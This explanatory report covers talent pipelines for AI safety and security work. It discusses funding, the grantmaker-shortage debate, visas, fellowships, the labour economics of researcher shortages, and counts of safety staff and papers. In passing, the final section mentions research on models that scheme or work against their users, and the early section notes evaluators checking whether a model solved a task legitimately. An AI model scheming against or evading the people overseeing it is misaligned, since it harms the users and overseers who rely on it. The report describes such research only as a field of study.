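# Talent pipelines for AI safety and security: scholarships, fellowships and visas for researchers

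## The claim of a talent shortage and the measures proposed

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems. It covers technical research, policy and evaluation, which means testing AI models for dangerous abilities. AI security means protecting AI systems, their infrastructure and their weights from theft, tampering and attack. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Several people who fund and employ safety researchers say the world spends too little on this work partly because too few people can do it or supervise it. Governments, charities and companies have proposed or started remedies ranging from faster visas to new degrees. Others in the field think the shortage is exaggerated or that employers cause it themselves.

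### The work and who pays for it

A safety researcher might study what goes on inside a model as it produces an answer, or design ways to control a model when it misbehaves. Engineers build and run tests of models, which takes more labour than one would guess. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to find out whether it solved a task by brute force, or failed one only because the question was faulty. Security specialists harden data centres, vet staff and guard against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a better model's answers. Policy analysts draft rules and brief officials. Research managers supervise other people's projects. Grantmakers decide which people and projects a foundation will fund, and often look for someone to start a project that doesn't exist yet.

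AI companies fund their own safety and security teams. Among governments, Britain has the largest operation. Its AI Security Institute, which also does a great deal of safety testing, employed around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the bloc's AI Act, has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the federal standards agency NIST and runs on about $15 million a year, by IFP's estimate.

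Charitable funding for AI safety has grown very fast. Donors gave about $9 million in 2017. In 2025 a single foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave over $400 million, and it plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. These figures come from *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, whose main funder is Coefficient, as the author discloses.

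### What the claim says, and who makes it

The claim is that money for AI safety goes unspent, or nobody offers it in the first place, because too few people can do or supervise the work. It combines two separate ideas, a talent shortage and underinvestment. A talent shortage exists when employers cannot fill posts with people able to do the work at the pay they offer. Underinvestment exists when additional spending would bring society more than it costs. A field could have many empty posts and still spend the right amount, or have many good applicants and spend far too little, for example because AI companies bear only part of the cost of any harm they cause. The claim therefore requires evidence that there is a shortage, that there is underinvestment, and that the first causes the second, which is much harder to show than that hiring is difficult.

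In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (2026), a managing director at Coefficient, writes that a new grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that if the foundation hires one fewer, "those millions will just sit in an account for another year". Some months earlier, in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Muehlhauser (2025) wrote that funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support. Jake Mendel writes in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that if the foundation isn't doing something readers want, the likely reason is that its staff lack the time to think about it or the expertise to judge it.

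Ajeya Cotra (2023) had made a similar point in *New roles on my team*. She estimated that the same foundation had recommended about $25 million in technical safety grants the year before, and thought that more staff could readily double that amount. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that there are 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide.

All of these writers work or have worked at one foundation, and most of the posts also advertise jobs. They may still be right, since a funder knows better than anyone how much money it has, but their accounts are closer to one source than to several independent ones. 80,000 Hours has heard the same from other major funders, which it doesn't name.

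*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a survey of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, finds that fellowships produce plenty of young researchers but that experienced people who could mentor them are scarce. Organisations therefore pick recruits who need little guidance. Information security skills also appear to be in short supply, since nearly half of the AI company posts on 80,000 Hours' job board asked for them and very few programmes train people for that work. By its own account, the survey relies heavily on a few prolific writers, including Coefficient's grantmakers. A Center for a New American Security report on AI preparedness, CNAS (2025), finds that technical expertise is concentrated in a handful of companies while government officials try to catch up.

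### Who disputes it

On 17 May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander answered Muehlhauser in a comment under the post. He named five organisations that he said could make good use of an extra $10 million immediately, including the model evaluator METR and MATS, the best-known research fellowship. Another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, takes on temporary grantmakers for a month or two, sometimes including Alexander, and distributes millions of dollars this way. Alexander argued that Coefficient could copy this method if it works, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop using it if it doesn't.

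Muehlhauser replied that an organisation can do good work and still have a funding gap. It may want other donors to avoid depending on Coefficient. Its last grant may be too recent for staff to look at it again, or it may be waiting in the queue. It may also be able to spend more money usefully, but not usefully enough to meet the return Coefficient requires. A lack of staff does explain the queue, but an organisation just below the required return is short of money, and an extra grantmaker applying the same rule would not change that.

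Muehlhauser's better defence is that the new recruits would spend most of their time working out what the field lacks and finding founders to supply it, which takes far more hours per dollar than judging applications. This is plausible, but it would mean that the money is unspent because nobody has started the projects it could fund, not because there are too many proposals to read.

Another commenter calculated that, with 1,400 people in AI safety and 50 grantmakers, each grantmaker would have 28 people to look after, or about three organisations of ten, which hardly seems like an overload. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the useful comparison is with the number of people who could be working in the field if someone paid them. That is a fair point, but the grantmaker gave no estimate of that number.

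The field also turns away many applicants. More than 3,700 people applied to a policy fellowship at the Federation of American Scientists, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). *On revolutionary love in AI safety* (2026) describes a panel in May 2026 at which speakers told an audience that included recently rejected applicants how urgently the field needed people. One angry commenter under Muehlhauser's post argued that an employer with even one qualified candidate and a post still open isn't short of talent. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* gives the usual answer, that hundreds apply, few have what the employer wants, and those few get several offers each. The number of applications can't settle the dispute, since it shows how many people want the work but very little about how many could do it.

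CAISI is perhaps the most awkward case for the claim of a talent shortage, because what it lacks is simply money. IFP estimates that it would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the government has asked of it, over five times what it has. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) shows a planned rise from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, which would still leave CAISI far below that estimate.

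### One path through the pipeline

A talent pipeline is the sequence of courses, programmes and first jobs by which people enter a field and become senior in it. A physics graduate who reads about AI risk, for example, might start with an online course. BlueDot Impact, which runs the best-known ones, has reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now have full-time AI safety jobs, by 80,000 Hours' count. So most go no further than the course, though some only ever wanted to learn about the subject.

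A fellowship is a paid research placement with a mentor that usually lasts three to twelve months. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. Reviewers with thousands of forms to read can give each one very little time, so good candidates are rejected more or less by chance. The alternative is a doctorate, which takes about five years and may tie the student to a supervisor with other interests.

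Suppose Maya finishes the fellowship. Employers want someone who can work alone, which a person with six months' experience can't yet do. An AI company may offer her far more money to make models more capable. A government post may require a citizenship she doesn't have. The EU's AI Office, for example, hires only EU citizens, and Transformer found it advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 while technical staff at top AI companies could earn seven figures.

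If Maya stays for some years, she would probably help the field most by supervising others. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that AI safety rewards research more than management, so a good researcher has little reason to switch. Training programmes also favour research. Two organisations that run them expect about 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and only around 300 of any other sort. IAPS, a policy institute, received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for the job of helping to run it.

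### The measures

The fullest American plan for a remedy came in 2021, before most of this debate, from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up to advise on keeping the country's lead. NSCAI's *The Talent Competition* summarises the plan. The commission saw only two ways to get more talent, growing it at home and attracting it from abroad, and wanted both. To grow talent at home, it proposed a second National Defense Education Act, after the 1958 law that followed Sputnik, to support students of mathematics, computing and statistics and to fund schools and retraining. To attract talent from abroad, it proposed widening the O-1, the temporary visa for people of "extraordinary" ability, whose criteria suited academics with publications better than people who excel in industry. It also proposed giving green cards to foreigners who earn science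 and engineering doctorates in America and have a job offer, and doubling the total number of employment-based green cards.

Congress did not pass the education act or the proposal to give green cards to doctoral graduates. The House approved a version of the green card proposal in 2022, but negotiators left it out of the CHIPS and Science Act. Changes to the O-1 visa made more progress because officials could reinterpret existing rules without a new law. *Identification and Development of AI Talent in the United States*, a student policy paper by Myers, reports that new guidance under President Biden raised both applications and approvals. The second Trump administration has shown little interest in going further. According to Lawfare, a legal and security publication, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios talked about electricians when the subject of foreign scientists came up, and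 he proposed no visa reform.

The commission wanted more AI experts of every kind, so its package would have helped the companies building powerful models at least as much as the people trying to make them safe. British visa plans are similarly broad. The Tony Blair Institute called for a dedicated AI talent visa (Times Higher Education, *Blair calls for UK to create new 'global talent AI visa'*), and a minister has since promised to refund visa fees and speed up processing (City AM, *AI minister promises UK visa fast-track for global talent*).

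Proposals that name safety or security mostly concern hiring and short placements. A presidential order of June 2026 directs the federal personnel office to recruit more cybersecurity staff through Tech Force, which places technologists in government for limited terms, and a companion memorandum creates a reserve of vetted outside AI experts. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes both and announces a fellowship to place experienced people in federal offices quickly. IFP wants a foundation attached to NIST that could raise private money for fellowships. A Senate bill would extend NIST's authority to hire critical technical experts through 2035, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications for about 40 contract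 posts in 2027, budget permitting.

The slower measures have fewer advocates. In a June 2025 memo, FAS asks the government to fund research on AI assurance and security in ways that draw in early-career scientists. The National Science Foundation's report on AI scholarships (NSF 2024) lists AI oversight and safety practitioners among the staff that federal agencies will probably need. The foundation has since made its first awards for scholarships that combine AI with cybersecurity and require students to work for government in return. The recipients include 14 universities, according to MeriTalk's *CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service*.

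This tilt is partly due to impatience. IFP noted in August 2026 that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to do all of AI research by 2028, whereas a doctorate begun in 2026 ends around 2031. The times in the table are rough estimates based on the usual length of each application, contract or course.

| Measure | Time until a researcher is at work | Where the person comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
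| Secondment | Weeks to months | A company, university or another agency, on loan | Outside experts in the US security reserve |
| Direct hiring | Months | Another employer, or a recent degree | Tech Force; the EU AI Office's contract posts |
| Visas | Months | Abroad, already trained | A wider O-1; Britain's fee refunds |
| Fellowships | 3 to 12 months | A neighbouring field, or a recent degree | Horizon's rapid placements; MATS |
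| Scholarships | 2 to 4 years | University students | The NSF's AI and cybersecurity awards |
| Doctoral funding | 4 to 6 years | New graduates | Research grants of the sort FAS proposes |
| University posts | 5 to 10 years | Students whom the new staff teach | New chairs in AI safety |
| School teaching | 10 years or more | Schoolchildren | The commission's education act |

Secondments, visas and direct hiring mostly move people who already have the skills. That helps the office or country that receives them, but an engineer who leaves one safety team for another doesn't increase the number of people in the field. Fellowships add people quickly, but most fellows are juniors who need experienced supervisors, whom people in the field say are in short supply.

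## When a lack of researchers limits spending: the economic theory

Economists have argued about shortages of scientists since the 1950s, when American employers said they could not find enough engineers. An employer that can't hire enough people can offer higher pay, which draws some people into the field and persuades some other employers to do without. Once pay has risen enough, the shortage ends. A shortage that lasts for years therefore needs explaining, as does a funder's inability to spend its money.

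Low spending on AI safety has at least three possible explanations. First, funders may not want more safety work than they already buy, in which case training more researchers would mostly leave them unemployed. Second, funders may want more, but the supply of researchers may be inelastic. Supply elasticity is the percentage rise in the number of workers that follows a one per cent rise in pay. When it is low, a bigger budget mostly goes to people already in the field. Third, plenty of people may be willing to do the work, but the field may lack absorptive capacity, meaning the supervisors, managers and grantmakers it needs to take in new people or money and use them well.

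The shortage of researchers may also be a result of years of scarce funding. Donors gave AI safety very little in 2017, so a student choosing a career then had few jobs to aim for, and many people who might now be supervising others never entered the field. A funder who sees today's unfilled senior posts could be right that the limit this year is people rather than money, but wrong to conclude that more money wouldn't help. Part of the solution would be more funding, kept up for long enough that people trust it to last.

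### What counts as a shortage

Some of the disagreement arises because "shortage" has several meanings. Veneri (1999), in *Can occupational labor shortages be identified using available data?*, sets out three that the economists David Blank and George Stigler distinguished in 1957. The first is that there are fewer workers than society ought to have, as when a government wants smaller classes and counts the teachers it would take. The second is that employers want to hire more people at the going rate than are willing to work for it. The third is that demand at recent salaries is growing faster than supply, which Blank and Stigler thought the most natural sense in a free market. People who say that the world needs more safety researchers because the danger is so large are using the first meaning. They may well be right, but a shortage in that sense can exist even when nobody is offering to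 pay for more researchers.

Blank and Stigler compared engineers' pay with that of other occupations. According to the Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government*, engineers' salaries had fallen since 1939 relative to those of doctors, dentists, lawyers, factory workers and clergymen. That is hard to reconcile with a long shortage of engineers.

Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, explained how a shortage could last even in a market that works. If demand jumps once, pay rises until the shortage disappears. But if demand keeps rising, the salary needed to fill every post keeps rising too, and employers' offers lag behind it. Employers take time to notice that they can't hire at the current salary, and then to decide how much more to offer and for how many posts. Workers take time to hear about the better salaries and act on them. Arrow and Capron called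 this a dynamic shortage. It is worst where demand rises fast and for a long time, supply is inelastic, and employers and workers react slowly.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the number of researchers employers want grows by 100 a year, and each extra $1,000 of annual pay reduces vacancies by 10, because more people apply and employers give up on some posts. Suppose also that each year employers raise annual pay by $1,000 for every 20 vacancies. Vacancies then climb towards 200. At that level, annual pay rises by $10,000 each year, which removes 100 vacancies a year, as many as growing demand adds. Vacancies stay at 200 for as long as demand keeps growing at that rate, with pay $20,000 below the level that would fill every post.

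*Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands* (Arrow, 1958) proves the general result. In the simplest case, with a single occupation, let X be the number of unfilled posts, g the yearly growth in demand, c the number of vacancies that each extra unit of pay closes, and k the speed at which pay responds to vacancies. Then dX/dt = g − ckX, so the shortage settles at g/(ck) while pay rises by g/c a year, which doesn't depend on k. If the employers in the example react twice as fast, the shortage settles at 100 posts instead of 200, but pay still rises by $10,000 a year. Steadily rising pay is therefore evidence that demand is outrunning supply, but it doesn't show how many posts are unfilled.

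Arrow's model also covers occupations whose members can do one another's work. When demand grows for some of these occupations, pay usually ends up rising in all of them. This makes salaries an unreliable sign of a shortage of safety researchers. Many of these researchers could work on an AI company's products instead, so their pay would rise if product teams were hiring, even if safety funders weren't.

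All this assumes that pay can change. Veneri gives the example of American school districts that pay every teacher on one scale and so can't match what private firms offer mathematicians. Other employers could pay more but refuse, because they would then have to give their existing staff a rise too. When pay stays flat, k is zero in the model and vacancies keep growing. Walter Franke and Irvin Sobel, who studied six skilled and technical occupations around Chicago and St Louis in the 1960s, therefore defined a shortage by funded posts that stayed empty for a long time. Their definition suits government AI offices with fixed pay scales much better than a test based on salaries does.

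Statistics alone are not very good at identifying shortages. Veneri checked 68 American occupations for fast employment growth, fast pay growth and low unemployment between 1992 and 1997. Seven met the criteria, including pilots, dental hygienists and purchasing agents, but Veneri found reports of a shortage in only one of the seven, special education. Warnings from employers and officials have a poor record too. Freeman and Salzman recall in *Engineering in a Global Economy* that the US National Science Foundation joined in the shortage warnings of the 1980s, which were based on misused data, and that its head eventually apologised.

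### What a bigger budget buys

Suppose a field spends its whole budget B on pay, so that B = wL, where w is average pay and L is the number of researchers. Let L = A·w^e, where e is the supply elasticity and A sets how many people would do the work at a given salary. Substituting the second equation into the first gives B = A·w^(1+e). Pay therefore grows in proportion to B^(1/(1+e)), and the number of researchers grows in proportion to B^(e/(1+e)).

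If the elasticity of researcher supply, e, is 0.5, doubling the budget increases the number of researchers by about 26% (a factor of the cube root of 2) and the pay of each by about 59%. Other elasticities give very different results.

| Supply elasticity | Rise in researchers when the budget doubles | Rise in pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2.4 | 63% | 23% |
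| 5.7 | 80% | 11% |

Suppose a hypothetical field has 500 researchers who earn $200,000 each, and the elasticity is still 0.5. Doubling the field's budget from $100 million to $200 million would increase the number of researchers to 630 and their pay to about $317,000. Each of the 130 new researchers would cost the funder about $770,000, because nearly $59 million of the new money would go to raises for the original 500.

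A shortage of researchers could cause underinvestment if a funder is large enough that its spending raises salaries. The funder counts the raises as a cost, but for society they are mostly a transfer, so the funder stops spending too early. A small funder has no such reason to stop because its spending doesn't affect salaries. Coefficient Giving is probably large enough to affect them.

Most research spending goes on salaries, so if the supply of scientists hardly responds to government funding, that funding should raise their pay. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found this effect in American pay data. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, reports the estimates for the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984, when federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of the economy.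 The extra spending raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. According to *rerouting the pork barrel*, mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, got no such rise, so a general boom in engineers' pay is an unlikely explanation.

Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research subsidies achieve may be 30 to 50% too high. Subsidies also raise salaries at employers that don't receive them. A computer maker with no federal money, for example, has to match the higher salaries of electrical engineers, so it does less research of its own. If a large AI safety foundation funds a richer employer, a small charity could likewise have to pay more for researchers and do less research.

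### Romer's case for subsidising supply

Romer used this to criticize twenty years of American innovation policy. Spending on research is the number of scientists multiplied by their average wage, and research output rises only with the number of scientists. A single subsidized firm can hire more scientists, but if the total number is fixed, firms as a whole can't, and the subsidy goes entirely into higher wages. Tax credits and grants to companies had raised demand for scientists, but hardly anyone had asked where the additional scientists would come from.

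One possible defence of the subsidies is that research needs equipment as well as people. Romer replied that a government wanting more equipment should subsidise equipment, which accounted for only 5 to 7% of university research spending. This defence is stronger in AI safety, where experiments on large models can use a lot of computing power, which a funder can buy without hiring anyone.

A defender of subsidies could also argue that they move scientists to better projects, even if the total number of scientists stays the same. Romer noted that even strong supporters of the programmes hesitated to claim that officials choose projects better than the market does. But moving people is much of the purpose of AI safety funding. A funder who hires an engineer away from making models more powerful adds a safety researcher, even if the total number of engineers doesn't change.

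Romer doubted that higher pay would bring in more scientists, even eventually, because of how universities work. When an assistant asked 60 leading graduate departments in science and engineering what their graduates earned, none supplied the distribution of salaries, while eight of ten business schools and seven of ten law schools gave salary information. Students can't respond to salaries they don't know about. Universities also had little reason to expand science at the expense of other departments, and they graded science courses harshly. Among white students, 9% planned to major in engineering at the start, but only 5% graduated in it.

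Between 1986 and 1995, the number of American citizens earning science and engineering doctorates each year in the United States rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, while the number of noncitizens doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. Supply was therefore more elastic than Romer's simplest diagram assumes, but much of the additional supply came from abroad and depended on the country letting people in.

Romer aimed his remedies at students. The government could pay universities about $10,000 for each additional science or engineering degree, set national exams so that employers could see what graduates had learned, and offer promising school-leavers $20,000 a year for three years of later graduate study wherever they chose. It would award these fellowships by lottery, which would make it possible to measure whether they worked.

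The formula above shows when Romer's advice is good. The number of researchers grows as A^(1/(1+e)) multiplied by B^(e/(1+e)). With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling A, the number of people willing to work at a given salary, yields 59% more researchers on the same budget, while doubling the budget yields 26% more. Researchers might still prefer the bigger budget, since doubling A alone cuts their pay by 37%. Doubling both gives twice as many researchers at the old salary. At an elasticity of 1, doubling A and doubling the budget add the same number of researchers, and above 1 doubling the budget adds more. The formula doesn't give the cost of doubling A, which is an empirical question about training programmes and visas.

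### What later work found

Later evidence counts fairly strongly against a fixed supply, at least over a decade. In *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets*, Lynn, Salzman and Kuehn (2018) studied American petroleum engineers, whom oil companies wanted in large numbers after decades of hiring very few. Between 2003 and 2013, average pay rose by about 25% and employment by 58% in one official survey. In another, pay rose by about 35% and employment by 200%. Dividing employment growth by pay growth gives supply elasticities of 2.4 and 5.7. The number of bachelor's degrees in the subject grew more than fivefold between 2003 and 2015, and at first nearly all the additional graduates were Americans, contrary to what Romer had seen in other fields.

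The gap between 2.4 and 5.7 shows how rough these figures are. Lynn and colleagues also point out that a small profession can grow by a large percentage without needing many people. AI safety is small too, and it can recruit from machine learning and software engineering, so its supply elasticity for beginners is probably well above 0.5 over several years. The old assumption holds up better over a single year. *Workforce Trends in Computer Science* (Bound and Morales, 2016) describes the classic view that supply is inelastic in the short run because more people must first finish degrees.

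In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) studied changes in the budgets of five American agencies since the Second World War. They estimated returns of 140 to 210% on non-defence research, with more innovation and higher business productivity in the long run. Spending that only raised salaries could not have produced these gains. Goolsbee may still be right about the early years of a boom and about defence, where the effect on pay was clearest.

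### When supervisors are the limit

An elasticity treats all researchers as alike, but a field can have many capable beginners and nobody free to supervise them. In the comments under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser writes that people straight out of university often make good grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, but that the foundation can hire only so many before it needs more experienced managers to supervise them.

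Economic theory raises the question of why the foundation doesn't offer higher salaries to fill these jobs. If a new grantmaker moves $30 million in the first year, an extra $300,000 in salary is 1% of that, yet Muehlhauser says that hiring rounds routinely end with fewer hires than planned. Perhaps no plausible salary would produce more good grantmakers. Perhaps the foundation, like Veneri's reluctant employers, doesn't want to pay newcomers far more than the people who would manage them. Or its standards may be so high that pay makes little difference. Absorptive capacity also depends on how careful a funder wants to be. One commenter asked why the foundation doesn't simply investigate grants less thoroughly, and another thought that funders in the field were already doing so.

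A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how fast supervision can grow. A field has 100 mentors, each mentor takes three juniors, and a fifth of the juniors become mentors after three years. The 100 mentors train 300 juniors, of whom 60 become mentors, so the field then has 160 mentors. They train 480 juniors, of whom 96 become mentors, bringing the total to 256 after six years. In general, the number of mentors grows by a factor of 1 + js every three years, where j is the number of juniors per mentor and s is the share who become mentors. Here that factor is 1.6, or about 17% growth a year.

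Changing one number at a time gives the following.

| Change to the model | Mentors after 6 years | Mentors after 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 655 |
| The field starts with 200 mentors | 512 | 1,311 |
| Each mentor takes six juniors | 484 | 2,343 |
| Two-fifths of juniors become mentors | 484 | 2,343 |
| Juniors become mentors after 18 months | 655 | 4,295 |
| A fifth of existing mentors leave every three years | 196 | 384 |

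Halving the time it takes to produce a mentor does more than doubling anything else, because the growth compounds twice as often. Over six years, bringing in 100 experienced people at the start does slightly better than doubling the number of juniors each mentor takes, and it is probably easier to do without lowering the quality of supervision. A mentor with six juniors may train all of them badly, and someone promoted after 18 months may not know enough to supervise anyone.

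This model does not include money. Doubling the budget in the first year produces no extra mentors for three years unless the money attracts them from elsewhere or keeps current mentors from leaving. Keeping current mentors may be the better use of the money. If a fifth leave every three years, perhaps for better-paid work at AI companies, the field has 60 fewer mentors after six years and 271 fewer after twelve than if none had left.

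### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about things that people can count.

| Explanation | Pay | Vacancies | Unspent money | Rejected applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funders don't want more safety work | Flat, or falling behind similar jobs | Few, and quickly filled | Little, because budgets are small | Many who could do the job |
| Supply is inelastic | Rises almost as fast as budgets | Many at every level while pay catches up | Some, until employers raise their offers | Few who could do the job |
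| Supervisors and grantmakers are too few | Rises fastest for senior people | Senior posts stay open, and employers offer few junior ones | A lot, and for years | Many juniors who could do the job with supervision |
| Money was scarce for years | Rises only after funding does | Mostly senior | None in the lean years, then a lot | Many in the lean years, fewer who could do the job once posts multiply |

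Large numbers of rejected applicants are consistent with nearly all of these, unless someone finds out whether those applicants could do the work, and whether they could do it alone.

Unspent money is more informative, but it can also mislead. A foundation may be saving for later years, or it may be holding money back because proposals miss its required return, which is a case of the first explanation. If supply is merely inelastic and employers are free to raise pay, raises should soon use up the money. Money that stays unspent for years while capable juniors lack jobs is fairly strong evidence of a shortage of supervisors or grantmakers.

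Past scarcity of money is the hardest explanation to test, because in any single year it looks the same as a lack of supervisors. The two differ in timing. If past scarcity is the cause, the number of experienced people should follow funding with a delay of some years, and the shortage should ease by itself as long as funding continues. However, a surge of public interest in AI could produce the same pattern by attracting both donors and researchers.

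Different explanations may also hold for different employers, as the contrast between CAISI and Coefficient suggests.

### How long each remedy takes

Suppose a government or foundation decides early in 2027 to pay for more researchers. The rough dates below are based on the assumptions that universities can offer places to people who have already applied, that fellows and master's graduates can supervise others three years after starting research, as in the mentor model, and that doctoral graduates can supervise as soon as they finish. Romer puts a doctorate at four to eight years.

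| Measure | Training starts | Researcher at work | Could supervise others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa for an experienced researcher | None needed | 2027 | 2027 |
| Fellowship | Mid-2027 | Late 2027 to mid-2028 | About 2030 |
| Master's degree | Autumn 2027 | 2028 to 2029 | 2031 to 2032 |
| Doctorate | Autumn 2027 | 2031 to 2035 | 2031 to 2035 |

A fellowship puts someone to work at least three years sooner than a doctorate. But if the field mainly lacks supervisors, the quickest doctorates produce them only about a year later than fellowships do, and doctoral students do research while they train. Only a visa can add a supervisor immediately, and it has to go to an experienced researcher, because a new graduate would be another junior who needs a mentor.

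A slow measure can take effect after the need has changed. In 1971, the labour economist Richard Freeman described how this can happen even when nobody makes a foolish choice. High pay attracts students, who take years to qualify. While they train, pay stays high and attracts more students. When they all graduate, pay falls and applications collapse, which leads to the next shortage. Economists call this a cobweb, after the shape it makes on a graph of supply and demand.

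Petroleum engineering went through most of the cycle. First-year enrolment in the United States rose from 1,388 in autumn 2011 to 2,153 a year later. Those students were due to graduate in 2015 and 2016, but oil prices fell sharply in 2014, and only two-thirds of the 2015 graduates found jobs in the industry, compared with 95% the year before. Mississippi State University, which had suspended its programme in 1995, reopened it in 2014 and had 67 students by autumn 2015, although it had expected 25. Lynn and colleagues report that the two Texas departments that had historically been the largest limited their growth, but other universities grew larger than them. Official forecasters also misjudged demand. As late as 2008 they expected employment in the occupation to shrink, and their 2014 handbook predicted growth of 26% over a decade, which they cut to 10% two years later.

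Training can also go wrong when funding pays for students but not for the jobs they hope to get. American life-science research funding grew quickly and paid for many graduate students. But by 1995, according to figures Romer cites, 39% of those who had finished a doctorate five or six years earlier had no permanent full-time job in science or engineering, up from 11% in 1973. Butz, Bloom and colleagues (2003), in *Is There a Shortage of Scientists and Engineers?*, warn that adding workers without adding jobs at least ten years ahead is destabilising.

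The need for AI safety researchers could change for several reasons. Funders might lose interest, a line of research might turn out to be useless, or AI systems might take over much of the work before a doctoral student finishes. A degree in machine learning or computer security carries less of this risk than one built around a single safety problem, because its holder can work on something else. But a funder who rejected every slow measure on these grounds in 2017 would have passed over students starting doctorates in AI safety. Those students would have finished between 2021 and 2025, and some of them would now be supervising others.

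## Counts of researchers, money and job advertisements

In September 2025, the most detailed headcount of AI safety put the field at about 1,100 full-time staff, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. In spring 2026, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* noted that the field still lacked a reliable count for 2026. Money and publications have grown much faster than headcount and are easier to track.

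### The headcount of 2025

The compiler used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations that focus on AI safety, and listed 70 technical ones and 45 others. The compiler then looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and guessed how many people worked full-time on safety. The guesses for organisations that were still active came to 620 technical staff and 489 others. A later version of the lists gives 604 and 500.

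People who knew the listed organisations said some of the guesses were too low and others too high. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley thought it had 18 technical staff, not 10. Someone at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on anything relevant. Britain's AI Security Institute is listed with 75 people, less than a third of its actual staff. The figures for AI companies also look low, with 40 technical staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

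The omissions probably matter more than the wrong guesses. The count misses academics who work on safety but call it something else, many Chinese groups, and anyone who spends only part of their time on the subject. The lists as first published also leave out BlueDot, Horizon and IAPS, and therefore some of the people who run the talent pipeline.

The field's growth rate is even less certain. The compiler's curve shows technical staff increasing by 21% a year, but it assumes that every organisation has always been as large as it was in 2025. It therefore includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded, and understates later growth. The same person had earlier counted 400 people in 2022, and an increase from 400 to 1,100 by 2025 is growth of 40% a year. That is probably too high, because the second search found organisations that the first had missed. At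 21 to 40% a year, the field would have reached 1,300 to 1,500 people by September 2026.

One reader noticed that the new count also raised the estimates for earlier years, and suspected that the true number of technical staff was 50 to 100% higher than the count, or 900 to 1,200 people. The compiler attributed the higher estimates partly to the longer list of organisations and partly to the assumption that their size was constant.

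### Publications

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) counts AI safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences. A language model used titles and abstracts to classify all 55,794 papers the conferences accepted from 2019 on, and labelled 2,328 as AI safety.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
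| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Between 2022 and 2025, the number of safety papers rose about fifteenfold, while headcounts of technical staff roughly doubled. Most of the additional papers came from people outside the field's organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a listed safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text could be retrieved had such a link. The count is thought to have missed about a tenth of these links, which would hardly change the result.

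This is fairly good evidence against a general shortage of people who can do publishable safety research. Many machine learning researchers evidently moved into the subject within two or three years without a safety organisation employing them, though some may only have relabelled work they would have done anyway. A conference paper also doesn't show that its author could run a project alone or would leave a university to do so.

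The number of AI safety papers depends heavily on how safety is defined. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) examined 69,290 papers from ten conferences and counted only research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. By that definition, safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of each year's papers. A first pass found 3,172 candidates over the six years, but Silva dropped 990 because a language model classified safety as only a minor topic in them. A second model gave the same result 85% of the time.

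Silva objects to the narrow definition, which AI companies use in their safety policies, because it treats racial discrimination by AI systems as a matter of ethics rather than safety. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers that remain under this definition mention race. Adding the 4,226 papers that Silva classed as AI ethics would almost triple the number of safety papers.

Conference papers also poorly reflect the work that safety employers want done. Interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers in Silva's count. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, deal with dangerous capabilities, scheming, biological risk or controlling models that may work against their users. Much of that research appears in reports and blog posts, which neither count covers.

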